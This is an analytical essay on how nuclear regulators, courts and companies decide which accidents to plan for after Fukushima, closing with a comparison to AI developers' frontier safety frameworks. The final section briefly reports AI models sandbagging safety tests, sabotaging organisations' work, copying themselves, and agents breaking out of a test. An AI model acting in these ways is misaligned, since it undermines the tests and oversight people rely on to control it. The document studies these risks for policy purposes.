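Japanese shareholders can sue directors for harming their company, and any damages go to the company. TEPCO's shareholders sued in March 2012, after the company's auditors had declined to. Such suits are rare in Japan because plaintiffs have no right to search the other side's files. *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, an essay for the US-Asian law institute USALI, explains that this one was possible because so much about the accident was already public.

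On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five defendants to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen. ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022) reported that this was the highest award in a Japanese lawsuit. It was more than 220 times the 59.4 billion yen awarded over hidden losses at Olympus, the camera maker. The sum, of which the four defendants could never have paid more than a tiny part, covered decommissioning, decontamination and payments to residents.

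The judges treated the forecast as a credible warning and considered measures other than a shutdown. They pointed out that TEPCO had made some rooms at Fukushima watertight and that other companies had done the same at their plants, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In 2021, the presiding judge, Yoshihide Asakura, became the first judge in any of the Fukushima cases to visit the site. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the shareholders, said seven other civil rulings had blamed TEPCO based on evidence also used in the criminal trial.

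The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025, three months after the final acquittals. The presiding judge was Toshikazu Kino (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The court found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, because the experts' forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (Associated Press, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, MarketBeat, 2025). The plaintiffs said that day that they would appeal to the Supreme Court. The executives owe nothing unless that court reverses the ruling, and it is unclear whether it has taken up the case.

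### How strong must a warning be?

None of the courts attached a number to a "realistic possibility", although the forecast contained one. It gave a probability of about 20% within 30 years for a tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench. Its authors counted three in roughly 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, or one in about 133 years. The chance of at least one in 30 years is then

1 − (1 − 1/133)^30 ≈ 0.20

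Such an earthquake would rupture about 200 kilometres of a zone roughly four times as long. If all parts of the zone are equally likely to rupture, one would occur off Fukushima about once every 530 years on average.

Miura compared the technical standards with an international safety goal, under which severe core damage at an existing reactor should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years. If every such earthquake off Fukushima would melt a core, somebody who gave the forecast only a 6% chance of being right would still have had to conclude that the plant missed the goal. If only one in five of those earthquakes would melt a core, as Kusano's analysis of the flooding might suggest, they would have had to reach that conclusion only if they gave the forecast at least about a 27% chance. A regulator applying the goal would therefore have had to act on a forecast that it thought was probably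 wrong, whereas the criminal courts would not expect an executive to do so.

There is a good case for the courts' caution. Seismologists can easily say that they cannot rule something out, and a power company that shut down its plants for every such statement would rarely run them. The executives had to choose among many warnings without knowing, as the judges did, which one would come true. It also seems harsh to convict a manager for doubts that the government's disaster planners shared.

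The other side can answer that the lack of acceptance was partly TEPCO's own doing. The company had not told NISA about the 15.7-metre wave, and it kept the question open by sending the forecast out for study. Miura objected to the same circular reasoning in the 2022 ruling. The majority held that TEPCO would not have sealed its rooms, since the industry had not thought much about flooding. In Miura's view, this rewarded the industry for its neglect.

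### Cheaper measures and lower thresholds

The high court held in the criminal case that the strength of the warning must match the burden of the measure. This principle supports taking cheap precautions. If TEPCO had to be nearly convinced of the danger before it was obliged to shut down a plant, a much weaker warning would have obliged it to seal a doorway. The criminal courts never applied the principle this way because the prosecution had not proved that works short of a shutdown would have been finished in time to prevent the accident.

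The shareholders also argued for an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). That would have avoided the doubt about whether doors could hold, but only if TEPCO had also moved the electrical panels. Some of the plant's generators were air-cooled and did not need the seawater pumps, but Kusano found that most of these would have failed even in the smaller, calculated wave because their panels were in a basement.

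Criminal guilt, civil liability and regulatory duty serve different purposes, which is a reason for them to have different thresholds. The argument for keeping the thresholds close is that a person either had reason to expect the wave or did not, and that a judgment for 13 trillion yen ruins a director about as thoroughly as a conviction. But a criminal court has to give the defendant the benefit of any reasonable doubt, whereas a regulator's job is to act while doubt remains. Under the German Kalkar standard, a regulator may not license a plant unless damage is practically excluded. In Japan, the residents and the prosecutors had to prove their case against the state or the executives, so uncertainty about the sea favoured those who had left the plant exposed to it.

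Kusano's duty to report has the lowest threshold of all. Muto could have doubted the forecast and still passed the calculation on to NISA in 2008, which would have meant only a meeting and some awkward questions.

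## Planning for accidents beyond the design basis since 2011

The Japanese judges had to decide how strong a warning must be before somebody has to act on it. After 2011, regulators tried to make safety depend less on that judgment. They kept the design basis but also asked operators to prepare for some accidents outside it, find out how far loads can exceed those a plant was designed for before it fails, and keep spare equipment that helps whatever the cause of the accident.

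### A second list of accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency published new design requirements for nuclear plants in 2012 and revised them in 2016. Its 2024 guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, explains how to apply them. Designers must now draw up a second list of accidents, called design extension conditions, which are more severe than the design-basis accidents or involve additional failures. Designers choose these conditions by engineering judgement as well as calculated probability, and plan practicable ways to prevent them or limit the harm.

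In some of these accidents, safety systems fail but the fuel stays largely intact. Typical examples are a station blackout and a failure of the control rods to stop the reactor. General Electric had once dismissed the control rod failure as not credible. In other accidents, the core melts. Designers must assume that this happens, even if they have made it very unlikely, and equip the containment to survive it. In the 1960s, by contrast, the AEC's task force treated better emergency cooling as a reason to stop worrying about melted cores.

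| Type of accident | Example | What designers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accident | Break in a large pipe | Little or no harm outside the plant, and no need for protective action there |
| Design extension condition, fuel largely intact | Station blackout | The core does not melt |
| Design extension condition with core melt | Molten fuel inside the containment | Protective action limited in area and time is enough |
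| "Practically eliminated" accident | Burst reactor vessel | It is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely |

The standard of proof is lower for the second list, the design extension conditions. Analysts must use cautious inputs for a design-basis accident but may use realistic ones for a design extension condition, and the equipment for handling it may belong to a lower safety class. This makes it affordable to plan for more accidents, but the safety margins may be thinner.

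The guide applies mainly to new plants. At an older plant, a station blackout counts as a design extension condition only if the original design had equipment for it. Otherwise it stays "beyond the design basis", and the operator looks for reasonable improvements at periodic reviews.

### Practical elimination and the Kalkar test

The IAEA uses the term "practical elimination" for accidents that could release radioactivity in large amounts, or too early to protect people nearby, and that no reasonable measure could make less harmful. An IAEA guide on containments used the idea in 2004, seven years before Fukushima.

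Designers should preferably show that such an accident is physically impossible. In some reactors, for example, the chain reaction weakens by itself as the core heats up, so it cannot run away. Such a proof must not depend on pumps, valves or operators, and it is possible for only a few accidents.

Designers must show with high confidence that each of the remaining accidents is extremely unlikely. The guide's examples include a burst reactor vessel, and the Freiburg court had wanted a concrete mantle at Wyhl to protect against that accident. Designers still don't have to build anything to contain the burst, but they must show that the steel has as few defects as possible and tolerates those that remain, that they know how cracks grow, and that inspectors will look for cracks throughout the vessel's life.

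The IAEA says that meeting a numerical target for an accident's calculated frequency does not excuse designers from further engineering analysis or from adding reasonable protection. Joint Project's *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), a paper on assessing nuclear projects that affect neighbouring countries, likewise rejects claims of practical elimination that rest only on a general frequency cutoff.

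Designers must also add up the frequencies of all the accidents they exclude. Suppose the target for large releases is one in a million a year, and a designer lists 50 ways one could happen, each with a frequency of one in 5 million a year. Each is below the target, but together they come to one in 100,000 a year, ten times the target. Without this rule, a designer could get any accident below a cutoff by dividing it into enough variants.

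The term "practical elimination" is close to the wording of the Kalkar order, under which damage must be "practically excluded". A low calculated probability is not enough to meet either test, but neither requires certainty, and both refer to current science. The German judges applied their test to any damage that would violate basic rights, while practical elimination covers only the worst releases. Designers deal with lesser accidents by other means.

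The tests also differ on the remaining risk: according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, citizens have to bear it, while under the IAEA's approach the authorities must still prepare for an emergency, even if designers have shown that every large release is practically eliminated. The IAEA also allows for cost more openly by asking for "reasonably practicable" measures, which is roughly what Marburger wanted German law to recognize. The Kalkar test binds German authorities, whereas the IAEA's standards bind states only if they adopt them or ask for the agency's assistance.

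### At what load does the plant fail?

In March 2011 European Union leaders called for "stress tests" of all the EU's nuclear plants. Operators carried them out, national regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries checked the regulators' reports. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

Regulators normally choose a load, such as a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, and check whether the plant withstands it. In the stress tests, engineers instead raised the assumed load until something important failed. They also assumed that the plant lost its power supplies and cooling water one after another, however unlikely that was, and calculated how long the fuel would remain undamaged.

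At Fukushima Daiichi, a test like this would have shown that the seawater pumps would fail if the water rose much above 6 metres, and that just above 10 metres it would reach the buildings that held most of the generators and switchgear. TEPCO's engineers could have found this cliff edge using a site plan and a list of doorways, without waiting for the seismologists to settle their dispute.

The IAEA now recommends a similar approach for natural hazards. Where experts cannot estimate frequencies with enough confidence, designers should add a margin to the design load instead of assigning a frequency to each level. Someone still has to decide whether that margin should be, for example, half a metre or 5 metres. A stress test shows the load at which a plant fails, but deciding whether to pay for more protection requires a judgement about how likely that load is.

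The European Commission reported in October 2012 that nearly all plants needed improvements. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. The Commission estimated that upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion in total for the 132 reactors then operating in the EU. Governments left deliberate attacks, the subject of the Brunsbüttel case, to a separate group on security.

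### A generator on the hill

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead ordered the operators of every American plant to prepare for all of a plant's reactors losing all alternating current and normal access to cooling water at the same time, whatever the cause. Operators bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. They also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more within about a day.

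A portable generator on the high ground behind Fukushima Daiichi would have escaped the wave in March 2011. Most of the plant's own generators stood in basements without flood protection, according to KernD (2022), the German nuclear industry's association. A portable generator also has its own cooling, so it doesn't depend on the plant's cooling-water pumps. At Onagawa, two generators stopped because the flood reached those pumps, according to the National Research Council.

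The generator helps only if workers get it running before the fuel overheats:

transport time + connection time + start-up time < coping time

The coping time is how long the plant can manage without the generator. If it takes two hours to clear a road through the debris and move the generator, two to lay and connect cables, and one to start the equipment, the whole job takes five hours. The fuel in Unit 1 lasted only four to seven hours, so the generator might have come too late. Units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for more than a day, which left plenty of time.

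But the generator would not have replaced the flooded switchgear or the wrecked seawater pumps. Workers would still have needed a dry place to connect it and portable pumps to get water into the reactors. Even a little electricity could have helped a lot, though, by powering the instruments and the steam-release valves.

At Fukushima, TEPCO brought in power trucks, and about a day after the tsunami, workers had laid a cable to a surviving panel at Unit 2. Then Unit 1 exploded and damaged the cable. A generator that arrived too late to save one reactor could therefore have been cut off from the others as well, so the IAEA recommends planning for accidents at several reactors at once. It prefers fixed equipment for the first hours, with portable equipment used later to restore lost functions.

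Where the generator is stored matters as much as how reliable it is. If it works nine times out of ten, it prevents 90% of the core melts that a long blackout would otherwise cause. If the flood that causes the blackout also has a 50% chance of reaching the generator, the generator prevents only 45% of them, and if the flood is certain to reach it, the generator prevents none.

### The 2019 American rule

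The NRC had also told operators in 2012 to re-estimate the earthquake and flood hazards at their sites with modern methods. Its staff then drafted a permanent rule that combined the two efforts: operators would have to keep the portable equipment and protect it against the re-estimated hazards.

On 24 January 2019 the NRC's five commissioners voted three to two for a weaker version of the rule, which was published that August as *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). Operators must keep the resources and procedures to cool the core and the stored fuel and to preserve the containment, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019). But the rule requires them to protect the equipment only against the hazards in the original design basis.

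The majority's reasons were mainly legal. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, the agency may demand changes at a licensed plant only if they bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, or if adequate protection of the public requires them. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the majority thought the staff had not shown that either condition was met. The commissioners had approved the use of the new flood estimates in 2015, but Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the majority did not think such internal memoranda could impose duties on operators.

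Commissioner Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, called this "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators released by the NRC (2019). He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the new hazard estimates necessary for adequate protection, a finding that would have exempted the requirement from the cost test. He said nobody who commented on the draft, including the industry, had questioned it. The majority also dropped requirements for drills, staffing and communications. Baran pointed out that most of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and did not account for climate change.

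Here a rule excluded a scenario that everybody involved knew about. Power Magazine reports that the NRC had told 33 plants to do detailed seismic risk studies because their new earthquake estimates exceeded the design basis. The last studies were due in December 2019, eleven months after the vote. The NRC staff's draft of the rule attributed most of its cost to dealing with the new hazards.

The majority had a reasonable answer, since the NRC could still order changes plant by plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* quotes the agency's promise to continue the site reviews outside the rule. An order for one plant can fit that plant's weaknesses better than a general requirement can. Many operators had also already taken the new estimates into account, so the vote did not necessarily leave their equipment exposed.

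The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) criticised the majority for letting operators rely on obsolete estimates. The criticism is especially persuasive for the portable equipment, which operators bought for events worse than the design basis. A store built to the old flood level may fail in such an event. Under the case-by-case approach, the regulator has to justify each change, whereas the draft would have put the burden of proof on the operators.

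### Japan's 2013 standards and the restarts

In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which, unlike its predecessor, is not part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. New standards took effect in July 2013 and made previously voluntary measures against severe accidents compulsory. Each plant must have mobile power supplies and pumps, protection against a tsunami larger than any on record at the site, and a separate facility from which operators can control the reactor after a terrorist attack. No important building may stand above a fault that could have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years.

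The standards also apply to existing plants, without a cost-benefit test like the one used in the United States. By 2023, operators expected to spend more than 6 trillion yen on safety measures. In 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for the anti-terrorism facility. Such facilities can cost 50 to 120 billion yen.

Even these standards do not require plants to withstand a giant volcanic eruption of the kind that could devastate much of Kyushu. In 2018 the NRA explained that such an eruption was unlikely while a plant was operating and that there was no sign of one coming. It also noted that Japan does not prepare for such eruptions in any other field, and concluded that society accepts the risk. This reasoning is close to the German judges' idea of a socially adequate burden. The exemption is more defensible than the old rule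 on blackouts, because such an eruption would kill far more people than the damaged reactors would.

The NRA has refused one application, for the second reactor at Tsuruga, in November 2024, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Nobody had proved that the fault was active, so the uncertainty counted against the operator, as it would under the Kalkar test. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, including one at Onagawa. On 21 January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. It shut the reactor down after an alarm and restarted it in February.

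That January, Chubu Electric admitted that its staff might have chosen earthquake data improperly for its Hamaoka plant, which stands on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had told the NRA that it calculated 20 versions of the expected shaking and used the one closest to the average. In fact, staff had produced many sets of 20 and picked from among them. The NRA, which had acted on an outsider's tip, stopped its review of two reactors and began an inspection.

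If the versions differ from one another by about 30%, the average of 20 varies by about 7% from set to set, and the lowest average among ten sets will typically be about 10% below the true average. Picking that lowest set can make the design earthquake too weak even when each calculation is correct. A reviewer who sees only the chosen set cannot detect this, however strict the standard.

### Back to "credible" risks

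American policy has moved towards looser regulation. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and issue final rules by November 2026. It also required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider the assumption that even the smallest radiation dose carries some risk, and set thresholds so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks".

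Supporters of the order can point to slow and expensive licensing, and to the harm from burning fossil fuels in the meantime. The order does not single out the 2019 rule, but its wording brings back the term that the AEC could never quantify. Data can support a threshold for pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, but no such data exist for the rarest floods and earthquakes.

### When more protection costs too much

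A regulator who plans for ever rarer accidents will eventually spend more than the protection is worth. If a measure lowers the yearly frequency of an accident by Δf for T years, and the accident would cost C, the expected benefit is

Δf × C × T

The European upgrades cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor. If an accident would cost €500 billion and the plant has 20 years left to run, the cheapest upgrades pay for themselves by lowering the accident frequency by one in 330,000 a year, and the most expensive by lowering it by one in 50,000. Reductions of that size seem plausible for a plant with an obvious weakness. But if the frequency is already one in 10 million a year, eliminating the remaining risk is worth only €1 million.

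Added equipment can also do harm. The IAEA tells designers to look for drawbacks, such as systems that start when they shouldn't. A new system also takes up operators' and inspectors' time, much as the industry had focused on large pipe breaks before Three Mile Island.

The figure of one in 10 million may be wrong, as Ord and colleagues' formula suggests, which is a reason to buy different protection, though not necessarily more of it. A portable pump usually costs less than a thicker wall and may also help in accidents that the analysis missed, while the wall helps against one hazard already analysed.

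### Deaths from replacing nuclear power

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi argue in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the caution after Fukushima killed more people than the accident did. When Japan's reactors stopped, power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. The economists used these regional price differences to estimate how much people in Japan's 21 largest cities cut their electricity use, and how many more of them died in cold weather as a result.

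They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they attributed to the accident, most of which resulted from the evacuation. The cities held about 28% of Japan's population, so the total would be around 4,600 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

The estimate depends on how much of the price rise the shutdown caused, because world fuel prices and the exchange rate changed too. It also omits pollution from burning extra fossil fuel, which would raise the total. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in a separate study that the government's power-saving campaigns at the time increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

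In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly power plant data to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors Germany closed after Fukushima had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimated that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

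Germany closed eight reactors in 2011. At the historical rate of one severe accident in 6,700 reactor-years, eight reactors would have one about every 840 years. For avoided accidents to offset a cost of even €3 billion a year from the closures, each accident would have to cost about €2.5 trillion, several times the usual estimates for Fukushima.

The result is less certain than this arithmetic makes it look, because it depends on how deadly fine particles are assumed to be and on what Germany would otherwise have built. The study assumes that Germany would have had the same wind and solar plants without the closures. Supporters of the exit say that it helped to drive the growth of renewables, while critics reply that the country could have kept its reactors, expanded renewables and closed coal plants sooner. Parliament may also give extra weight to a disaster that makes a region uninhabitable.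 But the coal deaths are a real consequence of that choice, and the people exposed to the pollution have hardly consented to the risk any more than a reactor's neighbours have.

Both studies measure the effect of shutting reactors down, not of making them safer. American operators added portable equipment while their plants kept running. Japan's reactors stayed off for years while operators rebuilt them to meet the new standards, the NRA reviewed them, and courts and local governments considered objections. These deaths are therefore evidence against long shutdowns, and against stricter standards only where the standards cause such shutdowns.

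### Deaths from the evacuation

Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", meaning deaths from the hardship that followed rather than directly from the earthquake or the tsunami. Miyagi Prefecture, where the tsunami killed about six times as many people, has recognised fewer than 1,000. The difference suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused many of the deaths in Fukushima, but local panels decide each case using varying criteria, and some of those who died had fled only the tsunami.

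Frail people suffered most. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed residents of five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma and found that their death rate after the evacuation was about 2.7 times the earlier rate. The rate differed greatly between homes, which suggests that survival depended a good deal on the care residents received during and after the move.

Radiation has had a much smaller measurable effect. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to exposure. One early projection estimated 130 eventual cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. Some risk analysts therefore conclude that the authorities moved too many people and kept them away too long.

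The low radiation figures are partly due to the evacuation itself and to the wind, which carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. On 12 March 2011 nobody knew how large the release would become or where the wind would take it. The first evacuation order is therefore harder to criticise than the decision to keep people away for years, when the authorities had measurements to go by.

Opponents of stricter planning cite these deaths as evidence that fear of radiation can be deadlier than radiation. Supporters cite them too, arguing that no one would have had to leave if the cores had stayed intact. Both can agree on the cheap measure of arranging vehicles, staff and a destination in advance for hospitals and nursing homes near a reactor. Such arrangements would have helped whatever the cause of the evacuation.

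## Which failures AI developers and lawmakers plan for

Regulators decide which accidents a nuclear plant must withstand. In AI, the companies that build the most capable systems made the first lists of severe risks to plan for themselves. They publish these lists in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a system reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their own rules.

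An AI model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Its developers cannot tell from the design what it will be able to do, so they test it after training. A reactor designer chooses a load, such as a flood height, and builds the plant to withstand it. AI developers instead list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and add safeguards if tests show that the model has any of them. They may never test for a capability that is not on the list.

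### Three lists of risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit entry test. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, so OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
- It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
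- It is new, in that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main "foreseeable paths" through which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum abilities a model would need for each path. It calls these minimums "critical capability levels". In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe.

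Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first concerns models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. The third concerns models that organisations rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work. The fourth concerns the automation of research, which Anthropic for now measures only in AI research.

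| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | No threshold | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Models acting against their developer's wishes | Mostly research | Tracked | Tracked |

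OpenAI had studied persuasion as a risk but stopped tracking it in April 2025. It explained that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Google DeepMind kept persuasion on its list of risks.

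OpenAI gives different reasons for leaving nuclear weapons off its main list: nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, and the materials are hard to get. Only the second reason concerns how likely the harm is, since the first is about what the company can test. A model is "sandbagging" when it performs worse in a safety test than in real use, which makes the other measurements unreliable. Sandbagging is on the research list partly because it fails the "measurable" criterion, as nobody can yet measure it rigorously.

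The research list still has consequences when a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category, because OpenAI must then show that its safeguards also work against a model that tries to undermine them. AI Lab Watch's critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to such models but complained that the passages on safeguards hardly mention how certain the company must be that the safeguards work.

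### Thresholds that move

When new evidence arrives, a developer can add safeguards or change the threshold. Anthropic, which logs its changes, included in its first policy a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint", which leads to more tests but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It no longer thought that such abilities, at the level first considered, called for stronger safeguards.

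In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin, a sixfold buffer between the models it had tested and the point of danger. It explained that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The IAEA, by contrast, recommends adding a margin for floods and earthquakes whose frequency is uncertain.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to say confidently that a model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Models cross the current threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

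Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second test is not met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

There is a reasonable case for this, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. But if progress by humans alone fell to half its former speed and AI doubled it, the total would look normal even though the company now depended on AI for half its progress. If human progress then recovered, the total could double without any further change in the models. Nuclear operators and regulators have also revised thresholds as they learned more, but a reactor's operator usually needs the regulator's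 agreement. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

OpenAI reached a threshold before it had finished planning for that threshold. Its framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says only that it will halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it expects to update the framework first.

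On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused many uses of Astra, continued those that met a new, stricter security standard, and decided that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

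Until that summer, OpenAI also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. It widened the monitoring after its agents broke out of a test in July. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Developers rarely publish the cost of covering a gap they had judged less important.

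### Who accepts the remaining risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses this risk and advises the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Every three to six months, they must explain in a public Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks.

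Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable if it reaches none of the company's levels, much as engineers treat a plant that survives the design-basis accidents. If a model does reach one, the company weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often similar harm has occurred. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

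All three companies also let their competitors' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. Google DeepMind may count the added risk of a release as low if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve any decision in which such reasoning plays a major part.

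Anthropic separates what it promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to make a promise it would not keep.

The argument has no close parallel in nuclear power, where shutting down one plant does not make another more dangerous. It is also easy to overuse. If ten developers each judge their own contribution small because of the other nine, together they may create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this by requiring the company to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

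Outside review is limited. Anthropic has to commission it only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and important parts of the report are redacted, or if the Trust asks for it. OpenAI calls in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It reviews them at each stage from training to release.

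### "Acceptable" in Europe, 50 casualties in California

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of German nuclear law. It covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components in machinery. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce them until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

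The article gives no figure for this, and in most cases the provider makes the judgment and checks its own compliance. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so a danger that none of these could reduce falls outside the duty, however serious it is. Under the Kalkar standard, by contrast, an authority must refuse the licence if nobody can provide the necessary precautions.

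Other articles cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm with actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, shows developers one way to comply. Developers who follow it must look for other risks as well as the four they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

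Under the code, each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and justifies where it sets the limit. It must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines, so the developer's judgment is not necessarily final.

The code may already have led OpenAI to widen its list of risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices met the code and California's law. It has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its main framework a year earlier, but manipulation is one of the four risks that the code requires developers to assess.

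California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they choose the capability thresholds themselves. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

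New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments replaced much of this with wording modelled on California's law.

| Text | Harm it covers | Who judges the risk first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Company leadership |
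| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Severe harm, and some significant harm | The company |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Usually the provider |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | The developer |

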